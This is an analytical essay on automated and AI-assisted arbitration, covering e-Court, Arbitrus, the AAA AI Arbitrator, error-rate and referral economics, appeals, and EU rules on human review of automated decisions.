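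Besides the automation, critics complained that customers didn't understand they could still choose a state court. The father of one defendant told a newspaper that the letter had given him no hint of this. Critics also questioned e-Court's independence from the insurers. e-Court charged €85 a case, although permission to enforce each award cost €124, and it would not explain who paid the difference. Netjes and Lodder infer that the client companies did.

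Some debtors also had to pay €133 for the bailiff's letter that summoned them. The minister for legal protection told parliament in April 2018 that bailiffs had no right to charge debtors for it, because delivering a summons to private arbitration was not part of their official duties. He also called decisions without any intervention by a judge "a point of concern" and said that the individual's situation should be assessed because a judgment has serious consequences. But he did not ask for a ban, and he accepted that arbitration could be electronic. The courts planned to send an e-Court award to the Supreme Court as a test case.

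Netjes and Lodder conclude that the objections were political and that e-Court gave defendants a fair trial. They also point out that the courts were competing with e-Court for the same fees. A Dutch lawyer, Matthijs Kaaks, put the courts' annual profit from debt cases at €200 million. That looks high, since on his own figures 400,000 undisputed cases at the top fee of €476, less €12 each in costs, would produce about €186 million. Even a much smaller profit would give the courts a financial interest in the outcome. But that interest wouldn't resolve the complaint about the letter, and Netjes and Lodder partly agree with the critics about consent, saying e-Court should obtain it explicitly if it ever resumes.

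The suspension is therefore weak evidence of whether the software decided claims correctly. No one published an audit in which humans investigated a random sample of the undefended claims to find out how many customers owed the money. A few hundred cases would have been enough for a useful estimate.

### How Arbitrus decides

Arbitrus tries to automate the contested cases that e-Court left to humans. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) describes how the system works in unusual detail, though it is partly a sales document, since Gandall and McLaren run Fortuna Arbitration.

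After the parties have exchanged briefs, evidence and written answers, the software converts the text into numerical features. Several classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, then vote on the result: a win for the claimant, a win for the respondent, a partial win, or a category covering dismissal and other outcomes. Votes from classifiers with a better record of accuracy count more.

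A language model has to justify the chosen result. To find legal authority, the system searches a database for past cases whose issues and rules resemble those in the dispute. A set of AI agents called Ra.ai filters the cases by state, ranks them and drafts the analysis. If a draft doesn't fit the dispute, Ra.ai looks for other sources and tries again. The system made 26,617 requests to language models to write 100 test opinions.

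This design settles who wins before the reasons are written. Human judges often start from a hunch too, but a judge who can't justify hers in a written opinion can change her mind. In Gandall and colleagues' process, a weak draft leads to a search for better sources, not a new vote on the outcome.

One of their published examples seems to show the problem. A fictional woman, Emily Carter, applies for health insurance, sends the extra document the insurer requests and hears nothing more. Arbitrus ruled for the insurer, but in its analysis it criticised the insurer's poor communication and ended by suggesting that the denial "may not be entirely justified". A human judge who wrote that sentence would have to reconsider the ruling or rewrite the reasons. The researchers who graded the opinion recorded no fault in it.

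### Whether it matches human arbitrators

Gandall and colleagues state that Arbitrus "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now". To test the system, they had AI write 100 short disputes, with a complete brief for each side, and human researchers checked Arbitrus's opinions for three kinds of error. They found no invented facts or authorities, no undecided issues and two opinions that cited irrelevant law.

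This was a good result for early 2025, when commercial legal research tools produced made-up material far more often. But the grades did not measure whether the right side won, and no human arbitrator decided the same cases. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues leave the comparison with arbitrators to future studies. Their test therefore supports the claim that Arbitrus can write relevant opinions with real citations, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Arbitrus judges as well as a person.

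The claim of no inventions also needs a margin of error. A system that invents something in 3 percent of opinions still has about a 5 percent chance of producing 100 opinions with no inventions. At e-Court's volume of 20,000 cases a year, that rate would mean 600 awards a year containing something invented.

Respondents won 66 of the 100 disputes, including 10 of the 12 about insurance. Gandall and colleagues say this could reflect a structural bias but think it more likely that the respondents had the better legal arguments. They could have tested this by designing some cases that the claimant should clearly win, as Klerman and Spamann did with the car accident.

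The researchers recorded only which side won each test dispute, so the results don't show whether Arbitrus would subtract $9,000, $6,000 or nothing for the defects in the flooring. At the time, the company had a human check the amounts because language models were unreliable at arithmetic without a calculator. The results also don't show how Arbitrus would handle a case in which the contractor never replies, because every test dispute came with two full briefs.

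It is also unclear how automated Arbitrus is. Gandall and colleagues planned for a person to review each new client's first few arbitrations, and for the company to phase out that review once the system proved reliable. Fortuna's rules require a human agent to sign every award and to review rulings that end a case early. The company may review anything else but does not have to. An award could therefore carry a human signature and still be an automated decision in the sense used here.

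A dissatisfied party can ask for a human appeal only on narrow grounds. It can argue that Arbitrus broke the procedural rules, invented a case or fact that mattered, or relied on irrelevant law, but not that the system gave the evidence too little weight. If Arbitrus accepted the subcontractor's account of the phone call, the contractor couldn't appeal on that point. Even a successful appeal can lead only to a corrected award or a new decision by Arbitrus, not to a reversal on the merits.

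### What it costs

Fortuna claims that Arbitrus cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, but its fees vary with the size and type of claim. A business claim of up to $75,000 costs $2,500 to file and another $2,500 to close, which the losing party pays. A claim above $500,000 costs $10,000 to file plus 1 percent of the claim, up to $250,000. Consumers pay two fees of $225 for claims of up to $75,000.

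The saving is also much smaller for small disputes. Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator charging $500 an hour would need 21 hours for a claim under $75,000, for a total of $10,500. Arbitrus would charge $5,000, about half as much. For the flooring dispute it might save nothing, because its fees would be nearly four times the AAA's flat arbitrator fee of $1,350 for an expedited case, and 21 percent of the $24,000 claim. The AAA also charges administrative fees, but the comparison still favours the human.

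Automation could make arbitration much cheaper. Gandall and colleagues put the computing cost at about $10 for every ten to twenty pages of opinion, excluding model maintenance. A provider that charged close to this cost could make it worthwhile to bring claims of a few hundred dollars, for which human arbitration is too expensive.

Speed is a clearer advantage. LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025) reports that the company promises decisions within 72 hours. Under the rules, the 72 hours start after the written hearing, and the earlier stages can take four weeks, but a total of about a month is still fast for a contested case.

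### Agreeing to a margin of error

If the alternative to an imperfect decision is no decision, people may reasonably accept some mistakes. Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence, Probabilistic Dispute Resolution, and the Small-Claims Wasteland* (2024) proposes that parties agree by contract to use an AI platform with a known margin of error, in return for a cheap and final answer to disputes that would otherwise cost too much to pursue. Henderson wants this to be voluntary and distinguishes it from adding AI to forced arbitration.

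The bargain is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a machine costs $50 a case, a human arbitrator costs $1,350, and the machine wrongly rejects valid claims 10 percentage points more often than the human does. If the claimant pays the fee, the machine is the better choice when

0.10 × claim < $1,350 − $50

The machine saves more than its extra errors cost on any claim below $13,000. On a $2,000 claim, it saves $1,300, and the extra errors cost the claimant $200 on average. On the subcontractor's $24,000 flooring claim, the extra errors cost $2,400 on average, so the human is worth paying for. If the machine's extra error rate fell from 10 points to 5, the threshold would double to $26,000 and the flooring claim would fall below it.

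A company with many disputes can reasonably judge an AI arbitrator by its average results. A general counsel told Above the Law that she would send any case worth less than about $50,000 to an AI "in a heartbeat", because her legal costs on such cases exceeded the amount at stake. A few wrong results would barely matter to her company, but a customer with only one dispute could lose it because of an error, and the AI's accuracy in other people's cases would not make up for that loss.

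A single margin of error can also hide which side the errors hurt. If 900 of 1,000 debt claims are valid, a system that grants every claim is wrong in 100 cases, and in each of them someone pays money they didn't owe. A system that rejects all the invalid claims but also 100 valid ones is wrong just as often, but its errors make creditors lose money they were owed. The providers of both systems could advertise a margin of error of 10 percent, although a customer who owes nothing would always lose under the first system and never under the second.

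A fair contract would therefore have to state two error rates, one for valid claims that the machine rejects and one for invalid claims that it grants. Even then, equal rates are fair only if each party expects to bring some claims and defend others. Above the Law's discussion of insurance includes a likely example. After paying a customer for a car accident, an insurer often tries to recover the money from the other driver's insurer. Two insurers that regularly bring these claims against each other would each gain from some errors and lose from others. A health insurer that only sues its customers would have good reason to prefer a system that errs towards creditors.

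Someone also has to measure the margin, and the provider has an interest in a low figure. An independent auditor could have human arbitrators decide a random sample of cases again, though they would sometimes be wrong too. To estimate an error rate of about 5 percent to within one point, the auditor would need roughly 1,800 cases. At $1,350 each, they would cost about $2.4 million, or about $120 per case when spread over 20,000 cases. Measuring the error rate on invalid claims, which matters to people who owe nothing, takes a larger sample because those claims are rarer. If one claim in ten is invalid, a random sample would need about 18,000 cases to include 1,800 invalid ones.

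The audit also applies only to the version of the system the auditor tested. After an update like the one that changed Claude's decisions in the Lemon disputes, a provider can't assume the old margin still holds. A provider could keep an old model in service for the length of a contract, but a newer model might make better decisions.

Fortuna's rules also let a party buy a prediction of how Arbitrus will decide a case before filing it, for example an 80 percent chance of winning. This could help both sides settle. But neither side has to disclose that it bought a prediction, and a company with thousands of similar contracts can learn far more from predictions than a customer with a single contract. Gandall and colleagues admit that companies are more likely to use the service. A company that files only the cases it expects to win could benefit from the system's errors even if nobody designed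 the system to favour it.

### Where things stand in 2026

*Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR?* (Maclachlan, 2026) describes the adoption of fully automated arbitration as still minimal, and no award from Arbitrus seems to have become public since its launch in February 2025. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* isn't fully automated, because a human issues its awards. So e-Court still has the only large body of experience with automated arbitral awards, and that experience comes mainly from undefended debts and software much simpler than a language model.

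We can't tell from that experience how often a modern system would be wrong, but a system that decides thousands of cases can repeat the same error in many of them. Suppose 2 percent of 20,000 cases depend on a standard clause about notice of defects, and the system misreads it. All 400 of those awards would be wrong in the same direction. If 100 human arbitrators shared the cases, some would probably misread the clause too, but others would get it right, and their disagreement might alert the provider.

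Once someone finds a repeated error, it is easier to correct than the scattered mistakes of 100 arbitrators. The provider can change one instruction, run all 400 cases again and identify everyone who should have won. But losing contractors may struggle to find the error, because awards are private and each contractor has only its own, which may come without reasons. Even if a contractor did find it, an American court would not set aside the award for a misread clause. Unless the provider has promised to reopen old cases, the correction helps only later parties.

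## Automated decisions with a human for doubtful or appealed cases

If a person had read even a few of those 400 files, the provider might have found the misread clause early. Paying people to read every file would cancel the saving from automation, so they can review only some cases, either those the system refers to them or those the losing party appeals.

### When a referral is worth its cost

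In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when a character-recognition machine should name a character and when it should give no answer. Giving no answer carries a penalty, but a smaller one than a wrong answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for questions with two possible answers. If the penalty for giving no answer is 20 percent of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when the estimated probability that its answer is right is above 80 percent.

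In arbitration, refusing means handing the case to a human, who costs money and can also be wrong. Let p be the machine's chance of being right in a particular case, h the human's chance of being wrong in it, L the loss from a wrong award and c the cost of the human's review. If the machine decides, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If the human decides, it is hL, plus c for the review. A referral is worthwhile when the first figure exceeds the second, which simplifies to

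(1 − p − h)L > c

This is still Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states in a form that lets the cost of refusing vary from case to case. Here that cost, as a share of L, is h + c/L, so the machine should refer a case when p is below 1 − h − c/L. The table shows the result for a human who costs $400 and is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Loss from a wrong award | Refer when the machine's chance of being right is below |
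|---|---|
| $300 | Never |
| $2,000 | 70% |
| $9,000 (the flooring counterclaim) | 86% |
| $24,000 (the flooring claim) | 88% |

Referring a $300 claim to a human costs more than it saves. Even if the machine were certainly wrong and the human certainly right, the review would save $300 and cost $400. The real cutoff is higher than $400. A machine choosing between two sides picks the likelier one, so if its estimates are accurate, p is at least 50 percent. Referral then lowers the chance of error by at most 40 percentage points, which is worth $400 only if the claim is at least $1,000. If the human charged the AAA's flat fee of $1,350, the claim would have to be at least $3,375.

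The smallest claims are therefore the first to lose human attention, however doubtful they are, if the provider counts only the sum in dispute as the harm from a wrong award. The harm is often greater. A customer who wrongly loses a $300 debt claim may also pay collection fees and find it harder to borrow. If the total harm is $2,000, the provider should refer the case to a human whenever the machine is less than 70 percent likely to be right.

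Human review can also be worth more when an error repeats. If one misreading affects 400 claims of $300 each, a single $400 review that exposes it could save $120,000. The formula leaves this out because it treats each case separately. One remedy is to group similar claims and have a person decide the question they share. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which revises the rules for settling consumer disputes out of court, lets dispute bodies group cases in this way if they tell the consumers concerned. It gives mass flight cancellations as an example of when grouping helps.

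### A caseload of 10,000

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, sending doubtful cases to humans cuts errors nearly in half. A machine deciding all 10,000 cases would get 8 percent of them wrong. Its error rate is 3 percent in the 8,000 cases where its confidence is high and 28 percent in the 2,000 doubtful ones. If the provider sends the doubtful cases to humans, who get 10 percent of them wrong, total errors fall from 800 to 440.

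| | Cases | Errors if the machine decides all | Errors with referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 8,000 | 240 | 240 |
| Doubtful | 2,000 | 560 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 440 |

At $400 each, the 2,000 reviews cost $800,000 and prevent 360 errors, or about $2,200 for each error prevented. Referring the whole doubtful group is worthwhile if a wrong award does more than about $2,200 of harm on average.

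The benefit comes entirely from picking the right cases. If the provider instead chose 2,000 cases at random and the humans got 10 percent wrong, total errors would rise from 800 to 840. Humans would probably do better on a random batch than on a doubtful one, but they would have to get fewer than 8 percent wrong to improve on the machine.

The humans' error rate in the doubtful cases matters just as much. A machine may be unsure because the evidence is evenly balanced, and a person reading it may be unsure too. If humans got 20 percent of the referred cases wrong, the total would be 640 errors. If they got 28 percent wrong, the provider would spend $800,000 without reducing the number of errors.

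A reviewer could reach 28 percent by approving whatever the machine proposed. In a 2026 lecture covered in Legal Futures' *Vos*, Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted that a judge faced with 1,000 decisions would end up approving the machine's recommendations. A provider can reduce this risk by having the human decide a referred case without seeing the machine's answer, though that takes longer than checking a draft.

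### Wrong and confident

Referral also depends on the machine's confidence scores. These are calibrated if they match how often the machine is right, so that it is right in 90 percent of the cases it scores at 90 percent. Theorists still treat Chow's rule as optimal, for example in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), but the proof assumes that the machine's probabilities are the true ones. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the true probabilities can't be known exactly in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

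*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. For the $9,000 flooring counterclaim, the threshold is 86 percent. If the machine reports a 99 percent chance of being right when the real chance is 90 percent, the error does no harm, because the machine should decide the case either way. But if it reports 90 percent when the real chance is 75 percent, it will decide a case that should have gone to a human.

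Suppose inflated scores move half the doubtful cases in the caseload of 10,000 into the confident group. The machine now decides 1,000 more cases and gets 280 of them wrong, while humans get 100 of the remaining 1,000 wrong. The total rises from 440 errors to 620, which removes half the benefit of referral. This would look like an improvement to the provider, which would notice only that it was referring fewer cases and paying less for reviews.

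A provider can get a confidence score from a language model by running each case several times and counting how often the same side wins. This works when the model's answers vary. But GPT-4.1 applied the wrong state's law in every Wyoming run of the car accident experiment, so it would have received a perfect confidence score for a wrong answer. Agreement among different models has a similar weakness. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, three times the error rate assumed here for the confident cases.

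Errors are even harder to detect in undefended claims. If the flooring contractor misses the email about the case, the machine will assign high confidence to its $24,000 award. Testing its calibration may not reveal the problem, because such tests usually compare the machine's decision with a human's on the same file, and the human would probably make the same mistake.

Referring the case on paper wouldn't help much either, since h is almost as high as the machine's chance of error. The $400 would be better spent on finding the contractor. A provider could require a phone call or a signed delivery before it grants any large undefended claim, whatever the confidence score. It could also set separate thresholds for different outcomes, as Fumera and colleagues proposed for unreliable estimates. For example, it might require 95 percent confidence before the machine orders a silent respondent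 to pay, but only 85 percent before it rejects a claim for lack of evidence.

The provider also needs to have people review a random sample of the cases the machine decides with confidence, because otherwise it would never learn how many of those decisions are wrong. Reviewing 400 of the 8,000 would cost $160,000, and the provider could then estimate a 3 percent error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. The reviewers would have to be free to contact the parties, or they would miss the machine's errors in undefended cases.

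### Who appeals

With referral working as intended, 240 of the remaining 440 errors are in cases that no human has seen. Appeals can correct some of these. The contractor may remember a phone call that nobody wrote down, or see that the award does not address its counterclaim. But a losing party has to notice the mistake, understand how to challenge it and afford the challenge. If half of the 240 wronged parties notice, 60 percent of those work out how to appeal, and half of those think it worth the money, only 36 appeal. A human who is right 90 percent of the time would correct about 32 of those awards.

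Some people who deserved to lose will also appeal. If 2 percent of the losers in the 7,760 correctly decided confident cases do so, the human hears another 155 appeals and wrongly reverses about 16. Appeals then reduce errors by only about 17 overall. At 5 percent, there would be 388 such appeals and about 39 wrong reversals, so appeals would create more errors than they corrected. A fresh human decision reduces errors only if the machine was wrong in a larger share of the appealed cases than the human will be. A provider can limit wrong reversals by telling reviewers to overturn only clear mistakes, but then more wrong awards will stand.

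The price of appeals affects small claims much as the price of referral does. Someone who wrongly lost $300 and has an even chance of reversal should pay no more than $150 to appeal. If an appeal cost $400 but the provider refunded the fee to winners, appealing would be worthwhile only if the chance of reversal were above 57 percent. Free appeals remove this barrier, but the provider has to recover the cost, probably by charging more for every case.

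Appeals can also make an automated system less fair when it errs equally against both sides. Suppose it makes 100 errors against companies and 100 against their customers. The companies have lawyers who read every award, and they appeal 80 of the errors against them, while the customers appeal 20. If the human corrects 90 percent of the appealed errors, 28 wrong awards against companies and 82 against customers remain. Total errors have fallen from 200 to 110, but customers now bear nearly three times as many as companies.

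Figures from British Columbia show that few people challenge a decision made without them. The province's Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, among other disputes, mostly online. Its members are human, but when a respondent doesn't reply, they generally assume the respondent is liable. The tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* counts 1,097 decisions against parties who had failed to respond or broken the tribunal's rules. In small claims, there were almost as many of these (1,044) as ordinary final decisions (1,081).

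In the same year, the tribunal ruled on 83 requests to cancel such decisions, about one for every 13 it made. It granted 73 of them, or 88 percent, generally because the respondent had never received notice of the claim. The high success rate suggests that people who ask usually have a good reason, but it doesn't show how many others missed the notice and never asked. The rate was much lower between April 2019 and March 2022, when the tribunal granted only 43 percent of requests. Granting a request only sends the case back for a proper hearing of both sides, so it doesn't mean that the original decision was wrong.

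A missed notice is about the easiest problem for a losing party to recognise and explain. Someone who lost because a machine misread a contract clause would have to study the reasons, if the award gave any, to find the mistake. A smaller share of these errors probably leads to appeals.

British Columbia once gave parties who had taken part a much stronger remedy. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Changes to the Notice of Objection Process* explains that anyone unhappy with a final small claims decision could object within 28 days, which cancelled the decision and let the parties start again in the Provincial Court. The province abolished this process for decisions made from July 2022. Objectors didn't have to find a mistake in the decision, which is the hardest step in an appeal. But a party with a weak case and enough money for court could also escape any decision it disliked, so the winner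 could never rely on the first result.

### Should a human always have the last word?

Vos has argued for years that courts could let machines decide first if people could still appeal to a judge. Montgomery (2023), in *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK*, quotes him as saying there must "always be the option for an appeal to a human judge". In May 2025, he suggested in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary) that injured people might prefer to have an AI set their compensation than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure. He thought the option to appeal to a judge would make the offer more attractive.

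By 2026 Vos was less definite about how far the right of appeal to a human should extend. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) expected machines to decide routine cases, at first only with the parties' agreement, but kept humans for final appeals about basic legal rights. Five weeks later, in *AI in Arbitration*, Vos (2026) left open whether every court case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. But in arbitration, he thought the parties could agree to make a machine's decision final, just as they can choose which law applies.

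That argument is convincing for two construction companies that negotiated their contract. It is weaker for e-Court's customers, who accepted arbitration as part of an insurer's standard terms. Vos himself wants people to give up a human judge only with "fully informed consent", which few consumers who click through a contract would give. The lack of an appeal also matters more in arbitration than in court. Judges can annul an award only on narrow grounds, so a party has a human appeal on the merits only if the contract or the provider's rules create one.

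His choice of compensation as a starting point is also hard to assess, because few tests of AI on legal disputes have measured amounts. He considers personal injury damages largely mechanical once a machine can read all the recent awards, and cites a French legal think tank, Le Club des Juristes, which recommended considering algorithms for such cases.

Another option is to let AI decide claims below a certain value without a human. Lord Briggs, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has suggested that there may be a threshold below which litigants would accept this, according to Wiggin's *AI and justice*. Briggs (2026) regards the use of AI to resolve civil cases as a democratic question that lawyers and judges shouldn't settle themselves. A threshold would reduce the number of cases a human has to decide, and Vos has claimed, in a lecture Legal Futures covered, that people with small claims often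 want a quick, free result more than a dependable one. This may be true of a company with hundreds of small claims, but a tenant who needs a $300 deposit back to pay next month's rent has more reason to care whether the decision is right.

### European rights to human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract, but in those two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Only individuals have this right, so neither company in the flooring dispute could use it.

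The European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged.

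The directive that allows bundling is more specific about dispute resolution. A dispute body that uses automation in its decision-making will have to tell the parties in advance and let them request a review of the outcome by a qualified, independent person on its staff. It will also have to inform them of this right. The rules cover automation that influences the outcome or the decision to accept a case, but not purely administrative tasks, so they appear to cover machine-written drafts as well as fully automated decisions. Member states must apply them from 20 September 2028.

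The directive removes some obstacles to an appeal. Consumers will know that they can ask for a review, and most should be able to afford one, since the directive favours free procedures or a nominal fee. They will still have to notice that something is wrong. The directive doesn't specify whether the reviewer must reread the whole file or may simply check the machine's reasons, which could determine whether the review catches any mistakes. It also gives both parties the right to a review, so a company could ask for one every time it loses while most of its customers never do.

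The directive wouldn't have helped e-Court's customers. It amends a 2013 law that covers consumers' complaints against businesses but not cases that businesses start against consumers. A homeowner who complains about a badly laid floor could demand a human review, but if the flooring company pursued them for an unpaid bill, they would have to rely on the GDPR.

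## Draft awards written by AI and signed by a human arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator sends every case to a person, who can approve, edit or rewrite the software's draft award before signing it. The person therefore sees even the cases that the software gets wrong with high confidence, which would be missed if only low-confidence cases were referred. However, the person sees each case with a proposed answer already written.

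The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched the system on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced plans to add other industries, other types of case and larger claims. According to the AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026, the platform accepted only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California.

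### From filing to signature

Both sides must agree to use the AI Arbitrator, either in their contract or after a dispute arises. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the flooring subcontractor files its $24,000 claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's. The contractor then has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the $2,500, and the case moves to ordinary arbitration if the contract already names the AAA. If it agrees, it can file its $9,000 counterclaim for another $2,500.

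This opt-in would have protected most of e-Court's silent customers. A contractor that misses the email hasn't agreed to anything, so the AI process doesn't start. The protection is weaker if the subcontract named the AI Arbitrator, because the contractor may have agreed to it years earlier. A contractor that agrees and later stops responding can still lose, since the case goes ahead without it. The AAA says the platform flags what is missing for the arbitrator.

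The two companies then take turns uploading their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and that side checks the summary. The AI then writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and both companies can comment on it. If the summary leaves out the email in which the contractor approved the floor, the subcontractor knows the email exists and has a financial reason to point out the omission. This review by the companies is probably the best safeguard in the process, although a small business without a lawyer might not realise that a missing email matters.

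The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The rules give no criteria for the choice, which is strange because the software is choosing who will check its work. If it favoured arbitrators who finished quickly, it would also tend to favour those who changed little in its drafts. A party can object on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence, and the AAA will then remove the arbitrator and have the software pick another.

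Once the companies have commented, the arbitrator gets a summary of each key issue to review and edit. For the flooring dispute, the issues might be why the floor lifted, whether the contractor gave proper notice of the defects, and how much the repairs should have cost. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. The arbitrator then moves to Award Builder, a set of screens that only arbitrators can open, for the amounts and the draft award.

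Suppose the AI concludes that the subcontractor used too little adhesive. Its draft awards the subcontractor $24,000 less the contractor's full $9,000 repair bill, or $15,000. The arbitrator agrees about the adhesive but finds only $6,000 of the bill reasonable, so she changes the award to $18,000 and signs it. The companies receive the award with brief reasons but never learn that the AI proposed $15,000.

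The parties have ten business days to ask the arbitrator to fix a clerical, typographical or calculation error. If the AI misread the notice clause and she missed the mistake, the rules don't let her correct it after signing.

The process also loses one advantage of a human arbitrator, who could call both companies when their written accounts conflict. Under the AI rules, she may consider only what is in the submissions and communicates with the parties through the platform or by email, so she has to decide whom to believe from the same text the AI was given.

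### What the parties don't see

| Material | The parties | The human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides' submissions | See them and reply | Sees them |
| AI summaries, timeline and list of issues | See them and comment | Sees them with the parties' comments |
| AI analysis of the issues | Don't see it | Sees it and gives feedback |
| Amounts and draft award | Don't see them | Sees them and can change anything |
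| Signed award | See it | Signs it |

The parties can therefore catch a factual omission early, but only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in the reasoning. The parties would also be good at catching these mistakes if they could see the analysis. If it overlooked the contractor's notice of defects, for example, the contractor would spot that in minutes.

If the parties saw the AI's draft, whichever company was losing would argue the case again, which would cost time and money. If the arbitrator then departed from the draft, the loser could point to it as proof that she was wrong. But keeping the draft private means that the parties can't tell whether she studied the file for a day or approved the draft after ten minutes.

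### Training and testing

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). The consulting firm McKinsey, whose AI division QuantumBlack worked on the project, says the AAA's lawyers and dispute specialists annotated more than a thousand past cases to create a dataset of arguments, evidence and decisions.

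It isn't clear what "trained" means here. An article in The Verge, quoted in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, describes the system as built on OpenAI's models. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions carefully written prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and gives them to the model with the question. The old awards may therefore be mainly examples and reference material for a general-purpose model. If so, a new version of the underlying model could change the drafts, much as an update to Claude changed who won the Lemon disputes. The July release notes list dozens of changes to screens, deadlines and buttons but don't name the underlying model or report any new test of its decisions.

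A system that learns from past awards also learns past arbitrators' mistakes. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, asks which cases the AAA used and who won them. Suppose the arbitrators in the archive tended to accept inflated repair bills. The system would probably accept them too, and a reviewer with the same professional habits would see nothing odd about $9,000. Human review is better at catching errors a human wouldn't make, such as an invented clause, than errors the system learned from the reviewer's colleagues.

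The AAA tested the system before launch. In *Practical Exposure to AI*, Didia (2026), the AAA's technology chief, lists an evaluation against completed cases, continuing checks based on the edits human arbitrators make, and a benchmark of "human parity" rather than perfection. The benchmark is sensible, but Didia gives no results. Judging human parity also requires knowing how often two arbitrators would agree on the same file, and the test cases must not have been used in training.

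The AAA doesn't seem to have published the system's accuracy, the number of cases it has handled, or how often arbitrators change its drafts. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not yet produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

Even if the AAA published how often arbitrators edit the drafts, the figure would be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and the arbitrators fix 60 of them. The correction rate would be 6 percent, and 40 wrong awards would go out. If the arbitrators became less careful and fixed only 20, the correction rate would fall to 2 percent and the system would seem to have improved, but 80 wrong awards would go out.

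A better test would be an audit in which a second arbitrator decides a sample of cases without seeing the draft. At $1,350 each, 200 decisions would cost $270,000. The AAA could also plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many its arbitrators find. This would be cheaper, but arbitrators may be more careful when they suspect a test.

### How much time and money it saves

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises construction cases that finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35 to 45 percent less. It now attributes the time saving, and a cost saving of at least 35 percent, to "early results from the AI Arbitrator". But *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same two figures on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing", so they can't have come from real cases. They may still be right, but the AAA hasn't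 published how many cases it tested or how it measured the savings.

Another figure suggests a time saving about twice as large. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the AAA's claim that the system can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a reduction of 50 percent at the low ends of the ranges and 40 percent at the high ends. A saving of 20 to 25 percent would cut the same case to only 45–60 days.

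The two claims could be about different things. Quinn Emanuel describes the percentages as savings over traditional documents-only arbitration, which is hard to improve on because it is already fast and cheap. Bloomberg Government doesn't state what kind of case normally takes 60 to 75 days. Quinn Emanuel also uses the word "starting" for the time saving, which fits the smaller figure, while the larger figure describes what "can" happen and may be closer to a best case.

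The deadlines in the AAA's own rules make 30 to 45 days look optimistic. In the flooring dispute, the contractor has ten business days to respond to the claim. Four more filings follow, two from each side, with ten business days for each. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline to comment on the summaries. That makes 55 business days, or 11 weeks, plus the time for comments and any extensions. Without a counterclaim, it would be nine weeks. Each deadline runs from the previous filing, so companies that file early will finish sooner, but they could speed up an ordinary arbitration in the same way.

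The parties use most of that time, and the AI does little to shorten it. The AI most directly shortens the time spent writing the award. Under the AAA's ordinary fast-track construction rules, the arbitrator has 14 days after the final submissions. Five business days is about a week, so the AI process saves roughly seven days, or around 10 percent of a case lasting 60 to 75 days, and the comment stage uses up some of that. This is only a rough check, because some arbitrators take less than 14 days and others take more. But a saving of 20 to 25 percent would need to come partly from something other than faster drafting, such as quicker administration.

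The cost claim is also hard to reproduce. If $2,500 is 35 to 45 percent cheaper than the ordinary process, that process must cost about $3,850 to $4,550. With an arbitrator's fee of $1,350, the AAA's administrative fees would have to make up the other $2,500 to $3,200. The savings might instead include lawyers' time, which usually costs far more than the arbitrator and isn't covered by the $2,500.

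In the flooring dispute, the two companies would pay a total of $5,000, or 15 percent of the $33,000 at stake. The contractor would pay $2,500 to pursue $9,000. A flat price suits a $70,000 claim much better, and it rules out claims of a few hundred dollars, where cheap decisions would matter most.

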